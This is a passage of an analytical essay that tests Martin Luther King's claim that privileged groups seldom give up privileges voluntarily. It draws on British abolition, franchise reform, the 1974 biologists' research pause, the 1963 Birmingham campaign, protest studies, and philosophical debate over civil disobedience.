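Douglass was speaking at a celebration of the end of slavery in the British West Indies, and that emancipation is a good test of his claim and of King's. Who Rules America?, a website on power in American society, traces the English campaign against slavery to 1785, when a divinity student named Thomas Clarkson won a Latin essay contest. Clarkson spent much of his life on the cause. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to free about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean.

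The slave owners behaved as King would have predicted. They lobbied against abolition for decades and gave way only when Parliament overrode them. They still received £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, while the people they had enslaved received none. The act also made most of the freed people work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for much of each week until 1838.

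Enslaved people in Jamaica helped bring about the end of slavery there. Beginning at Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of them stopped work or rebelled, and the authorities executed more than three hundred. The revolt persuaded some politicians in London that enslaved people would end slavery themselves if Parliament did not. Frederick Douglass credited both the rebels and the campaigners in Parliament.

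The British public is harder to reconcile with King's claim. More than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833, and taxpayers, who had little to fear from an uprising in Jamaica, paid the £20 million. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition came when the sugar colonies were declining and British capitalists had less use for them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave system was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

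If Drescher, Kaufmann and Pape are roughly right, a powerful nation made a large sacrifice for a mostly moral cause. But most Britons did not own slaves. They gave up cheap sugar and some tax money, and they used the state to take away other people's privilege. Their role was close to the one Niebuhr gave the neutral community. The case shows that people with power sometimes act on conscience, which Niebuhr had not denied, but it is little evidence of whether slaveholders would have done so.

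### The widening of the vote

In nineteenth-century Britain, a Parliament elected by a small, privileged minority of men repeatedly extended the vote to other men. Economists have debated why. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites did this to prevent revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson argued that frightened elites could not have kept the vote for themselves and bought off the poor with lower taxes or cheaper bread, because the poor would not have trusted an offer that the elites could withdraw once the danger had passed. Extending the vote was a more believable concession because it is harder to take back.

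In a simplified version of their model, a reform is worth *T* a year to the poor, a threat of revolution arises in any later year with probability *q*, and people value next year's gains at a fraction β of this year's. If the elites grant the reform now and afterward only when threatened, the poor can expect *T* + *qT*β/(1 − β). If the poor get the vote, they can secure the reform every year, which is worth *T*/(1 − β). With *T* = 1, *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the elites' offer is worth 1.9 and the vote is worth 10. Poor people who expect a revolution to bring them 5 will reject the offer but accept the vote. Oddly, elites who face constant unrest may be able to keep the vote to themselves, because the poor can count on them to keep granting the reform.

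The Reform Act of 1832, which enfranchised much of the middle class, fits this claim well. Riots broke out in Bristol, Nottingham and Derby after the House of Lords rejected an earlier bill, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming to prevent revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the farm laborers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

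Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered another explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). When few people can vote, a politician can win by doing favors for a bare majority of them at the other voters' expense. With a large electorate, each favor becomes too small to win anyone over, so politicians compete by providing things everybody can use, such as sewers and clean water. These became more valuable as Britain's cities grew. Most members of the elite could therefore gain by diluting their own votes, even without a threat of revolution. Lizzeri and Persico pointed out that local spending on public health rose over this period.

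Both explanations could be true of different reforms, and the evidence of fear is strongest for 1832. Neither gives much support to the hope that elites will yield to moral appeals, since elites are avoiding a loss in one account and pursuing a gain in the other. But in Lizzeri and Persico's account, elites act without pressure from the people they enfranchise, which is a counterexample to "never" if their decision counts as voluntary.

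Switzerland is a more awkward case for the claim. Women there could not vote in national elections until men approved it in a referendum. Two thirds of the men who voted rejected the change in 1959, and two thirds accepted it in 1971. Swiss women had campaigned for decades and marched on the capital in 1969, but nobody feared a revolution, and the secret ballot protected any man who wanted to keep voting no. Many men seem simply to have changed their minds. But women waited a very long time for this, and the men of the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused to let women vote locally until a federal court overruled them in 1990.

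### The biologists' pause of 1974–75

People who want AI companies to stop voluntarily often mention the molecular biologists who once did. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues told him it might be dangerous.

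In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would link DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. No government had ordered the pause, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk.

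The biologists had something to lose, because they worked in a competitive field and gave up some of its most exciting experiments. They acted before any protest movement existed and before the public knew much about the research. Their decision is a counterexample to the claim that privileged groups never yield without pressure, unless "pressure" is defined broadly enough to include a phone call from a worried colleague.

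The biologists' pause in research is much weaker evidence against "seldom." It covered part of the field for about seven months, and the biologists expected to resume the work and kept most of the authority to decide what was safe. They also would have been among the first victims of an accident in their own laboratories, while segregationists did not risk being segregated themselves. Finally, they had reason to think that politicians would set rules if they did not, and when members of Congress proposed a federal law in 1977, many biologists lobbied against it.

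### What "voluntarily" can mean

Whether these cases count against King's claim often depends on what "voluntary" means. If a concession is voluntary only when the group has no selfish reason to make it, the claim is nearly empty. A determined skeptic can always find a selfish reason, such as the Swiss men's wish to look modern or the biologists' fear of Congress, so no evidence could count against the claim. But the claim is false if "voluntary" only means that nobody used physical force, because strikes and boycotts have won many concessions without it.

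A more useful test is whether the group would have made the concession at about the same time if nobody had penalized it for refusing or credibly threatened to. If so, the concession was voluntary, whether it came from conscience or from self-interest unrelated to the protesters. Under this test, the slave owners were coerced and the biologists acted mostly voluntarily. The 1832 case remains open to historical argument.

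The definition needs refining in two places. Lizzeri and Persico's elites acted voluntarily, but they expected a net gain, and King's claim is interesting only when the group stands to lose. Compensation raises the same problem, since a group that receives full value for a privilege loses nothing on balance by giving it up.

Members of a privileged group can also disagree about whether to yield. In the historian David Chappell's account, as Westbrook summarizes it, civil rights leaders believed that a few white southerners would help undermine segregation, some would fight for it, and a larger number favored it but would rather see it end than take personal risks to defend it. If a southern city desegregates under these conditions, some of its white residents are glad, many have decided that resistance isn't worth the trouble, and some are furious. It makes more sense to ask whether the people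 who controlled the arrangement, such as the store owners or the city council, would have changed it without the pressure.

With these repairs, King's claim is roughly that a group that benefits substantially from an arrangement, and expects to lose by ending it, seldom ends it within a time its victims can fairly be asked to wait, unless someone makes the group suffer losses for keeping it. The claim isn't trivial, because moral argument could in principle move such groups regularly, which would make the claim false. The Swiss referendum and the biologists' pause don't refute it, because the Swiss men and the biologists gave up relatively little, and the men also took far too long.

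King calls it a "historical fact" that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily, but this is a judgment from well-known cases. Nobody has counted how often they do, and a fair count would need a list of the privileges they might have given up, including those they kept without anyone recording a refusal. Historians also write more about struggles than about quiet concessions, which may lead readers to overestimate how necessary struggle is. But groups like to describe their concessions as generous, which hides some of the pressure on them. King's claim is probably right for large privileges such as slavery and segregation, and less certain for small ones.

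The presumption that privileged groups seldom yield voluntarily means that anyone who recommends waiting must explain why a particular group is likely to yield without pressure. The eight clergymen cited the recent events in Birmingham as a reason. King could answer that the new mayor was still a segregationist, without claiming that oppressors never give way.

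## What forced concessions in Birmingham in 1963

The clergymen had some reason to think Birmingham was already changing. In November 1962 its voters abolished the three-man commission on which Bull Connor sat, a reform that white business leaders supported largely to get rid of him. Boutwell then beat Connor in the mayoral runoff of April 2, 1963. But the commissioners sued to serve out their terms, and for several weeks the city had two governments. According to EBSCO, Connor kept control of the police until the court ruled in May.

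King's organization and Shuttlesworth's began their protests the day after the runoff. By May 10 the downtown merchants had made concessions, but the city commissioners had not. A month later President John F. Kennedy proposed the kind of civil rights law he had put off for two years. The protesters had pressured all three, but each had different things to lose.

### A stalled campaign

A boycott of the downtown stores had started in the spring of 1962, when students at Birmingham's Black colleges urged people to shop elsewhere. Downtown business reportedly fell by as much as 40 percent. That figure probably describes the worst-hit stores or includes white shoppers who stayed away, because Black residents had at most about a quarter of the city's income to spend. They made up about 40 percent of the population, but Black workers earned less than half as much as white workers.

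The commission retaliated by cutting $45,000 from a surplus-food program that mainly served poor Black families. When some merchants took down their segregation signs, Connor threatened their business licenses. In the Letter, King blamed the merchants for breaking their promise but did not mention this threat. Some of them might have kept the promise if Connor had not threatened them.

Wyatt Walker planned a limited campaign of sit-ins and pickets for 1963. He expected merchants who were losing money to demand that the commission repeal the segregation ordinances. The organizers also asked for fair hiring, the reopening of parks and pools on an integrated basis, and a biracial committee to schedule further desegregation, according to Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign*. To enforce the boycott, volunteers patrolled downtown to shame any Black shoppers they caught buying, and Shuttlesworth recalled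 that they destroyed one woman's new fifteen-dollar hat.

The campaign went badly for a month. Connor's police arrested the sit-in protesters politely, and reporters found little to write about. According to the historian Glenn Eskew's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963*, in the Encyclopedia of Alabama, most Black residents stayed uninvolved, and established Black leaders worked against Shuttlesworth by negotiating separately with white officials. The city's Black newspaper called the protests "wasteful and worthless." After the court order of April 10, the authorities raised bail so steeply that the movement ran out of money. About fifty people went to jail with King on Good Friday. When he came out on April 20, few adults were willing to risk arrest, since they could lose their jobs.

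### The children's marches

James Bevel, one of King's organizers, proposed sending students instead. A family could get by more easily with a child in jail than with a parent in jail, and high school classmates already knew and trusted each other. King hesitated. Attorney General Robert Kennedy warned that nobody could accept a child's injury or death, and Malcolm X said that real men did not put their children on the firing line.

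On May 2 hundreds of students left the Sixteenth Street Baptist Church in groups, singing, and walked toward downtown. Police arrested more than six hundred, the youngest reportedly eight years old. That night a jail built for 900 people held about 1,200. Connor had no room for more prisoners, so the next day he used fire hoses and police dogs to try to keep another thousand students out of downtown. The water knocked children down and rolled them along the street. Newspapers around the country ran photographs of the scene on their front pages.

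Black bystanders responded by throwing bricks and bottles. Bevel moved through the crowd telling people, "If any cops get hurt, we're going to lose this fight." President Kennedy sent Burke Marshall, the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, to arrange a truce.

On May 7, about 3,000 demonstrators got past the police and filled the downtown streets and stores, stopping ordinary business. Police had made about 2,500 arrests since April. The sheriff and the police chief told Marshall they could control the situation for only a few more hours. Before dawn on May 8, white business leaders agreed to most of the demands.

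Marshall at first persuaded King to call off the protests in return for almost no concessions. In Eskew's account, Shuttlesworth, just out of the hospital after a fire hose injured him, held out for firmer terms. The two sides announced the agreement on May 10. Its terms, as given mostly in Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce*, fell well short of the May 8 demands listed in Real Time 1960s' *tentative agreement reached in birmingham*.

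| What the movement asked for | What business leaders accepted |
|---|---|
| Desegregation of lunch counters and other store facilities | Fitting rooms within 3 days of the last protest. Signs on restrooms and fountains to come down within 30 days, and lunch counters to start desegregating within 60, once a court had settled who governed the city |
| Hiring and promotion of Black workers in stores and industry | At least one Black salesperson or cashier within 60 days of the same ruling, and talks about further hiring |
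| Dismissal of all charges against demonstrators | Release on bond or on a promise to appear, and a recommendation to the city not to prosecute |
| A biracial committee to schedule the desegregation of schools and parks | A committee of business leaders, within 15 days, to discuss employment with Black residents |

Black leaders accepted promises in place of immediate action, according to Real Time 1960s' *full agreement reached in birmingham*. Contemporary press reports collected in The 60s at 50's *Tuesday, April 2* (2013) note that the accord bound business and civic leaders, not city officials.

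### Why the merchants yielded and the commissioners did not

Merchants stood to lose Black customers to the boycott and white customers to the disorder. Business leaders also worried about the city's reputation. Sidney Smyer, the real estate man who led their side of the talks, was at a Rotary convention in Tokyo in 1961 when the Japanese press printed a picture of a white mob in Birmingham beating Freedom Riders, who were testing desegregation on interstate buses. The journalist Barnett Wright recounts how much the picture embarrassed Smyer.

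Little in the record suggests that the white business leaders changed their minds about segregation. Smyer described himself as a segregationist who was not a damn fool, and his committee said the agreement was needed to prevent an "imminent explosion." In Gene Sharp's terms, this was accommodation, because the store owners could have held out longer but chose to settle.

The first small steps toward desegregation came exactly when the campaign peaked, which Fairclough (1986), in *Martin Luther King, Jr. and the Quest for Nonviolent Social Change*, argues can hardly be a coincidence. He cites A. G. Gaston, the city's richest Black businessman, who had opposed the protests and then said they gave Black negotiators a wedge they had never had before. He also quotes the historian Robert Corley, who studied the negotiations most closely and concluded that the protesters had "threatened chaos in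 a city whose leaders were now desperate for order." Fairclough is answering white southerners who argued at the time that the protests had only delayed an orderly change. Their argument has some merit, because many department store owners had enforced segregation reluctantly and had agreed in principle to take down the signs. The merchants would probably have desegregated eventually without the campaign, but there is no good reason to think they would have done it in 1963.

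Only about a tenth of Birmingham's Black residents could vote, so the city commissioners lost little by offending them and would have lost white supporters by giving way. The commissioners conceded nothing, even when the jails were full. Art Hanes, the commission's president, called the white negotiators "weak-kneed quisling traitors." On May 20 the school board suspended or expelled more than a thousand students for marching, but a federal appeals judge ordered the schools to take them back.

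### Luders's cost model

The political scientist Joseph Luders offered a general explanation of such differences in a 2006 article on how southern businesses responded to the movement. A target faces a disruption cost, which is what it loses while the protest continues, and a concession cost, which is what it would lose by granting the demand. It tends to concede when the disruption cost is greater. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book that extends the idea, Luders (2012) argues that the relative size of the two costs generally predicts what a target will do. A target wavers when both costs are high and usually does what its neighbors do when both are low.

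A single store with invented numbers illustrates the model. Suppose a department store sells $100,000 of goods a week, including $20,000 to Black customers, and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods. A boycott cuts sales to Black customers by 90% ($18,000), and picketing cuts sales to white customers by 10% ($8,000). The store loses $26,000 in sales, or $7,800 in earnings, each week. If the owner expects the protest to last ten more weeks, his disruption cost is $78,000.

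Now suppose the store owner desegregates alone, and a quarter of his white customers switch to the segregated store across the street for half a year. He loses $20,000 in sales a week, which reduces his earnings by $6,000 a week, or $156,000 over the twenty-six weeks. He will refuse to desegregate alone, even though the boycott is hurting him badly.

If every downtown store desegregates on the same day, white customers have no segregated store nearby to switch to, and perhaps only a twentieth of them leave. The merchant's cost of conceding falls to $1,200 a week, or $31,200 over 26 weeks, and he is better off giving in. This is a good reason for merchants to bargain as a group, as Birmingham's did.

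Connor's threat to revoke the store's license changes the result again. Closing for ten weeks would cost the owner $300,000, so even a one-in-six chance of it adds $50,000 to the expected cost of conceding. That brings the total to $81,200, and he goes back to refusing. The real merchants delayed their most visible concessions until a court had settled who governed the city, by which time they expected Connor to be gone. In the model, this delay makes sense because it lets them avoid the risk of his retaliation.

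Protesters can raise a store owner's weekly loss, or convince him that they will last for thirty weeks rather than ten. They can also lower the cost of conceding by pressing every store at once or by asking for less. The Birmingham movement did all four, and its supporters were least happy about asking for less.

One weakness of this explanation is that it depends on the costs the owner expects, which outsiders rarely know. After a store gives in, it is easy to say that disruption must have cost it more than conceding would. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher has to estimate the costs beforehand, for example from the type of business, since a downtown store, unlike a steel mill, depends on local shoppers. There is some evidence of this kind. Southern cities were more likely to desegregate their lunch counters if they had sit-ins, if opposition was weak and if Black customers had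 economic leverage.

### Washington and the national audience

Kennedy had reasons to do nothing. He needed southern Democrats in Congress, and most members thought that civil rights lost them votes. For two years his administration had handled racial crises one at a time. But after May 3 inaction became damaging too. The Soviet Union devoted up to a quarter of its news broadcasts to Birmingham and directed much of this coverage at Africa, where it was competing with the United States for influence. Robert Kennedy became convinced that such crises would keep coming, and began drafting a bill on May 17. The president announced it on June 11. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in July 1964, outlawing segregation in restaurants, hotels and theaters across the country.

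Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, describe this influence as indirect. Most of the protests targeted local businesses but had their greatest effect on national politicians.

The national audience had the least to lose and could offer only attention, votes and money. Between December 1962 and the middle of 1963, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent to 48 percent. Birmingham contributed to this rise, but so did two other events in the same months, Kennedy's June speech and the murder of Medgar Evers, a civil rights leader in Mississippi.

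It is unclear how much conscience moved the Kennedys. On the night of May 11, after a Ku Klux Klan rally outside the city, bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at the motel where King had been staying. A crowd rioted until morning, burning buildings and attacking police officers. According to Bhamwiki, the administration pushed for a law more because of the prospect of further riots than out of sympathy for the children. Fairclough also thinks the threat of bloodshed worried the Kennedys more than Connor's tactics did. He thinks King knowingly used their fear when he warned in the Letter that frustrated Black people would turn to nationalism if nonviolence failed.

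President Kennedy mentioned the possibility of legislation as early as May 7, four days before the bombs, so the riot that followed them cannot have given him the idea. By May 7, however, bystanders had been throwing bricks for several days. He was most likely responding to both the children's treatment and the danger of disorder, and no one can separate the two effects from this one case. Birmingham is at least not a clear example of nonviolence succeeding by itself.

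### Whether King changed his strategy

The political scientist David Garrow argued in *Protest at Selma* (1978) that King's strategy had two phases. Until 1962 King tried to persuade southern white people that segregation was wrong. After a long campaign in Albany, Georgia, failed, he gave this up and adopted "nonviolent coercion." From then on he staged confrontations in places where segregationists were likely to attack, so that northern opinion would push the federal government to restrain them. Garrow thought this "bordered on nonviolent provocation."

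In Fairclough's view, King had never relied mainly on persuasion. In 1957, just after leading a year-long boycott, King called a nonviolent mass movement "an object lesson in power under discipline." The people who helped him found his organization, among them Bayard Rustin and Ella Baker, had learned their politics on the New York left and thought of direct action in political terms. The Albany campaign also fits Garrow's account poorly. King said he would turn the city upside down, and the boycott there hurt white merchants badly enough that they wrote to the police chief to complain.

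On this view, the Albany campaign failed for tactical reasons. The police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had trained his officers for months to arrest people courteously. He reserved jail space in the surrounding counties and charged protesters with disturbing the peace to keep the segregation laws out of court. Thousands went to jail, including King, who went three times, but the federal government did almost nothing. King learned that no more than about 5 percent of a Black community would volunteer for jail. He also learned that the government would stay out unless the authorities were visibly brutal, so he needed an opponent less careful than Pritchett.

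Fairclough is more convincing on whether King believed in pressure. King told a crowd in Montgomery in 1955 that they needed the tools of coercion as well as persuasion. He also did not drop persuasion after Albany. During a campaign in St. Augustine, Florida, in 1964, with the Civil Rights Act about to pass, he still wanted the city's white residents to "admit that segregation is evil" and end it themselves.

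Garrow is right that the audience changed. In Birmingham the organizers came to depend on people outside the city much more than they had in Montgomery. Historians disagree about whether they planned this. Walker later said he had expected their opponents to "do something to attract the media," and Shuttlesworth recalled that facing Connor "was the thing." Eskew denies that the strategy called for violent confrontation. He points out that filling the jails had failed in Albany and that the Kennedys had so far been no help, so the organizers hoped at best for local reforms. He thinks Walker and King changed course in April, after reporters saw a police dog attack a protester. Walker and Shuttlesworth already knew the outcome when they gave their recollections, and the campaign's cautious opening fits Eskew's account. But the organizers knew Connor's record and can hardly have been surprised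 by the violence.

"Coercion" also only partly describes the new approach. The Birmingham protesters tried to win the northern public's sympathy, not coerce it, so that Congress would coerce the white South. Congress did so by passing a law.

Garrow also doubted that Birmingham had produced the Civil Rights Act. Members of Congress made only seventeen sympathetic speeches about Birmingham, compared with nearly two hundred after police attacked marchers in Selma in 1965. Fairclough replied that the comparison was unfair, because northern Democrats had much less to fear from the issue after their 1964 landslide, and that the bill came from the White House anyway. Roy Wilkins, who headed the NAACP, gave more credit to earlier struggles such as the Freedom Rides. Those struggles mattered, but Robert Kennedy had lived through them without proposing a law on this scale.

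### Wasow's test of Niebuhr's claim about onlookers

Niebuhr had predicted that nonviolence would help an oppressed group most with the neutral community, because onlookers would find it harder to treat the protesters as criminals. One city is not enough to test this prediction. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) compares the effects of Black-led protests across the United States between 1960 and 1972 in which the protesters were violent with the effects of those in which they were not.

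He measured votes using county results from the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. In his main analysis, a county counted as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants (in one data set) or ten arrests (in another) had taken place within a hundred miles during the previous two years. He compared each county with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between counties, such as those between a farming county and a suburb. He also matched exposed counties with unexposed ones that had similar populations. To study white voters, he looked separately at counties that were at least 90 percent white.

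In those counties, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow uses the Democratic vote to measure support for Black interests, which is reasonable for these years, when most Black voters had come to support the party and its opponents were appealing to white resentment.

Protests do not happen at random, so something else about these places might have changed the votes. He therefore studied the 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on April 4, 1968, using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets. If it rained in one county that week and not in another, the difference in protest was partly luck, and any later difference in voting is more likely to be an effect of the protest. He estimated that violence lowered the Democrats' vote share among white voters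 by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. As a check, he tried rainfall from before the assassination and from later in April, when few protests took place, and neither predicted the vote.

He then simulated the 1968 election ten thousand times without those protests, using a more cautious estimate of their effect, about 2 points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of the runs. This is the weakest part of the study, because the scenario assumes that King was not assassinated but adjusts the vote only for the riots. The assassination could have changed the campaign in other ways.

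To study how onlookers came to see the protests, Wasow drew 500 protests at random and collected 3,213 newspaper articles about them. "March" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests as in articles about violent ones, where "shot" was about three times as common. Reporters mentioned stores in both kinds of article, but they often described a boycott or sit-in when the protest was nonviolent and looting when it was violent. They still used the language of rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, and they wrote about riots when protesters were violent, even if the police held back.

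All of this supports Niebuhr. The evidence that violence repelled white voters is strong, because the rainfall test also supports it. But the evidence that nonviolence attracted them comes only from the county comparisons, since too few nonviolent protests took place in April 1968 to repeat the test. The gain of 1.6 points could decide a close election but was far from a mass conversion. Wasow also cites research that found benefits from violent protest, including higher welfare spending and, after the Los Angeles riots of 1992, more liberal votes on some education ballot measures. Ryan Enos, a political scientist who worked on the Los Angeles study, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the 1960s results to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones.

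The study also found that the *New York Times* gave more and longer articles to protests in which someone was violent, and placed them nearer the front page. A movement that gives up violence therefore gets noticed mostly when its opponents are violent, and only if cameras are there, a difficulty Niebuhr did not discuss. In February 1965 state troopers attacked a night march in Marion, Alabama, and fatally shot Jimmie Lee Jackson. Fairclough observes that this attack had much less impact than the beatings that television crews filmed in Selma a few weeks later, even though no one died from the beatings that day.

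### What the pressure did not achieve

Birmingham's merchants complied slowly. Smyer soon said that hiring one Black clerk within 90 days of the new government taking office would satisfy the agreement, while King and Shuttlesworth had expected much more. By the end of July the new city council had repealed most of the segregation ordinances and some lunch counters were serving Black customers, but the stores had not yet hired any Black clerks. The city did not hire a Black police officer until 1966. Eskew writes that Birmingham desegregated completely only after the Supreme Court upheld the Civil Rights Act in December 1964, in two cases, one involving a local restaurant, Ollie's Barbecue.

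Local pressure won only partial, grudging concessions, and federal law was needed to complete desegregation. This fits the cost model, because under a national law, businesses that desegregated no longer risked losing customers to segregated competitors.

Some white residents answered with more violence. Someone threw tear gas into Loveman's, a department store that had kept the agreement, and twenty people needed hospital treatment. On September 15 Klansmen bombed the Sixteenth Street Baptist Church, where the children's marches had begun, and killed four girls. The Klan had been bombing Black homes and churches in Birmingham for years before the campaign, and the campaign had not shamed these men into stopping.

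Not all onlookers were sympathetic. George Wallace entered three Democratic presidential primaries outside the Deep South in the spring of 1964 and won about a third of the vote in Wisconsin and more than 40 percent in Maryland.

King learned how much he had depended on distant onlookers when he used nonviolent protest against segregated housing in Chicago in 1966. The city had about a million Black residents, and his colleague Andrew Young had imagined a hundred thousand marchers, but the largest marches drew about 2,500 people, at least half of them white. Unlike the demands in Birmingham, open housing would change white neighborhoods in the North, so people who had watched Birmingham on television now had something of their own to protect. That year's civil rights bill, which included a ban on housing discrimination, died in the Senate. Fairclough writes that King concluded he now faced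 a national majority instead of a regional minority.

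## Whether civil disobedience persuades or coerces

By 1966 King needed concessions from a national majority that would have to pay for them, and he doubted that appealing to its conscience would be enough. In the same years, philosophers were using his Letter to build a theory of civil disobedience as only an appeal to the majority's conscience. Niebuhr would have found this theory too hopeful, because he defined coercion to include any protest that stops its targets from carrying on as before.

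The disagreement matters most in a democracy. Protesters who coerce their fellow citizens, rather than only persuading them, take part of the decision away from them and have to explain what entitles them to do so.

### Rawls's account

The Harvard philosopher John Rawls wrote the most influential theory of civil disobedience. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an excerpt from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law," usually done to change a law or government policy. People who engage in civil disobedience appeal to the majority's sense of justice and declare that, in their considered opinion, society is not respecting the principles of cooperation among free and equal people.

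The rest of Rawls's account follows from treating civil disobedience as a kind of speech. It has to be public because nobody can address the majority in secret. It has to be nonviolent because protesters who injure people, or interfere with their civil liberties, obscure their message. Protesters accept arrest and punishment to show that they respect the legal system as a whole. They may warn the majority, but Rawls held that the act "is not itself a threat."

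Rawls had in mind a nearly just society, a constitutional democracy whose citizens broadly accept fair principles but sometimes pass laws that violate them. Protesters in such a society remind the majority of what it already believes, so he wanted them to focus on serious, long-standing violations of basic liberties, which everyone can recognize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he thought racial segregation was clear enough to qualify but economic inequality was not.

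In the *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly," and accept the penalty. But he also wanted direct action to force a community to negotiate, which goes beyond persuasion.

The philosopher Guy Aitchison clarifies the difference between persuasion and coercion in *Domination and Disobedience* (2018), where he defines coercion as interfering with people's choices to make them do what they otherwise would not. The interference can make an option significantly worse, remove it by force, or mislead someone about it. A threat to sing in an irritating voice is too minor to count.

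### The democratic objection

Rawls, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer all limited civil disobedience to persuasion. Their shared worry can be set out as an argument:

1. In a fair democracy, citizens settle disagreements by argument and votes, and each has an equal say.
2. People who coerce the government or their fellow citizens can win without persuading a majority.
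3. A minority that wins this way overrides everyone else's equal say.
4. It is wrong to override the equal say of fellow citizens.
5. Coercive protest is therefore wrong in a fair democracy.

Anyone who thinks that coercive protest needs no special justification, including admirers of the civil rights movement, also has to accept the 2022 blockade of the bridge between Windsor and Detroit. Canadians who opposed Covid-19 vaccine mandates blocked the bridge, which carries about a quarter of the trade between Canada and the United States, for most of a week that February. The protesters could vote, and parties that favored mandates had won most of the seats in an election the previous September.

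One reply is that some people have no equal say, as was true of most Black residents of Birmingham in 1963. Aitchison distinguishes them from a minority that has lost a vote, which had a chance to influence the decision and may win next time. He thinks excluded people can use coercion as a substitute for the say they lack. He applies this to undocumented migrants and to people who can vote but whose complaints the public discounts, such as Black Americans who report racist policing. His argument is strongest where the law excludes people, because anyone can check who is allowed to vote. Informal exclusion is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree, and many groups that lose elections believe nobody listened to them.

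Aitchison also argues that politics already involves coercion before anyone protests. Suppose the major parties fear that companies will move jobs abroad unless the government weakens labor protections. Every party then promises to weaken them, so the policy appears to have majority support whichever party voters choose. The companies may not even need to state the threat. Protesters can offset this power with coercive pressure of their own, provided the domination is intense (it seriously harms people's basic interests) and entrenched (argument cannot be relied on to end it).

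The political theorist John Medearis goes further, arguing that coercion is so common in politics that movements need no special excuse for it. Aitchison answers that activists who said this could no longer object when corporations used their own power. He is right, and his reasoning supports pressure on the company that distorted the vote much better than pressure on the voters.

The theorists Daniel Markovits, Kimberley Brownlee and William Smith concede more to the objection. They would let protesters use limited coercion to get a neglected issue discussed, but not to dictate the result. Smith wrote in 2013 that protesters should step back once the public was debating the issue.

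This sounds like King's claim that direct action opens the door to negotiation, but the Birmingham merchants' broken promise of 1962 shows a problem with it. If protesters stop as soon as the other side agrees to talk, that side can prolong the talks indefinitely. Aitchison similarly argues that climate activists won the public argument for cutting emissions long ago, but that the fossil fuel industry still has enough influence to prevent the necessary policies.

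### King's turn to mass disruption

Livingston argues in *Power for the Powerless* that the Letter became the model of law-abiding disobedience just as King was moving toward something more forceful. The Letter attracted little notice at first, but editors reprinted it widely after the March on Washington in August 1963. Philosophers admired it but were uncomfortable with King's claim that unjust laws conflict with the law of God. Legal scholars replaced the law of God with the Constitution and described protesters as people who break a local law so that a higher authority will overturn it.

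Rawls presented his own version at a conference in 1966 and published it in 1969 as *The Justification of Civil Disobedience*. Livingston found Rawls's private notes on the lunch-counter sit-ins in the Harvard archives. In them, Rawls wrote that protesters could appeal to the Constitution "because our Constitution is just."

A month before that conference, King gave his organization a very different account. In the South, he said, the movement had needed only "potential power," the ability to rouse the public against plain violations of constitutional rights. In northern cities it faced real estate firms, zoning boards and the Democratic Party machine, and it needed "actual power." His example was that summer's strike by about 35,000 machinists at five airlines. After forty-three days they won a substantial raise, without having to convince the airlines that it was fair. King quoted Walter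 Reuther, head of the auto workers' union, who defined power as the ability to make General Motors say yes when it wanted to say no.

Riots were another reason for the change. Rioting broke out in the Watts district of Los Angeles in August 1965, five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. King came to see rioting as a response to powerlessness. He noted that after some riots police received hundreds of calls from people trying to return what they had looted, and he concluded that these people had wanted the experience of taking the goods more than the goods themselves. He hoped to turn the rioters' anger into nonviolent action that could "dislocate the functioning of a city without destroying it."

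In August 1967, King spoke to reporters about a march on Washington, sit-ins at the Department of Labor, blocked factory entrances and school boycotts. These ideas led to the Poor People's Campaign, which was to bring poor people of all races to the capital to demand billions of dollars for jobs, housing and relief. In March 1968 he told a rally in Alabama that the protesters would "so tie that town up" that it could not function. The government would then have to either fund the programs or live with a paralyzed capital.

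The comparison with the machinists shows a weakness in this plan. Airlines can't fly without mechanics, but Washington did not depend on the labor of unemployed people from Mississippi or Chicago. Because they had little to withhold, they would have had to obstruct other people, which is harder to sustain and more likely to cause resentment.

Nobody learned whether the plan could have worked. An assassin killed King on April 4, and Ralph Abernathy led the campaign that spring. Up to three thousand people lived in a camp on the National Mall for about six weeks, until police cleared it. They won some extra food aid but never tried to disrupt the city on the scale King had described.

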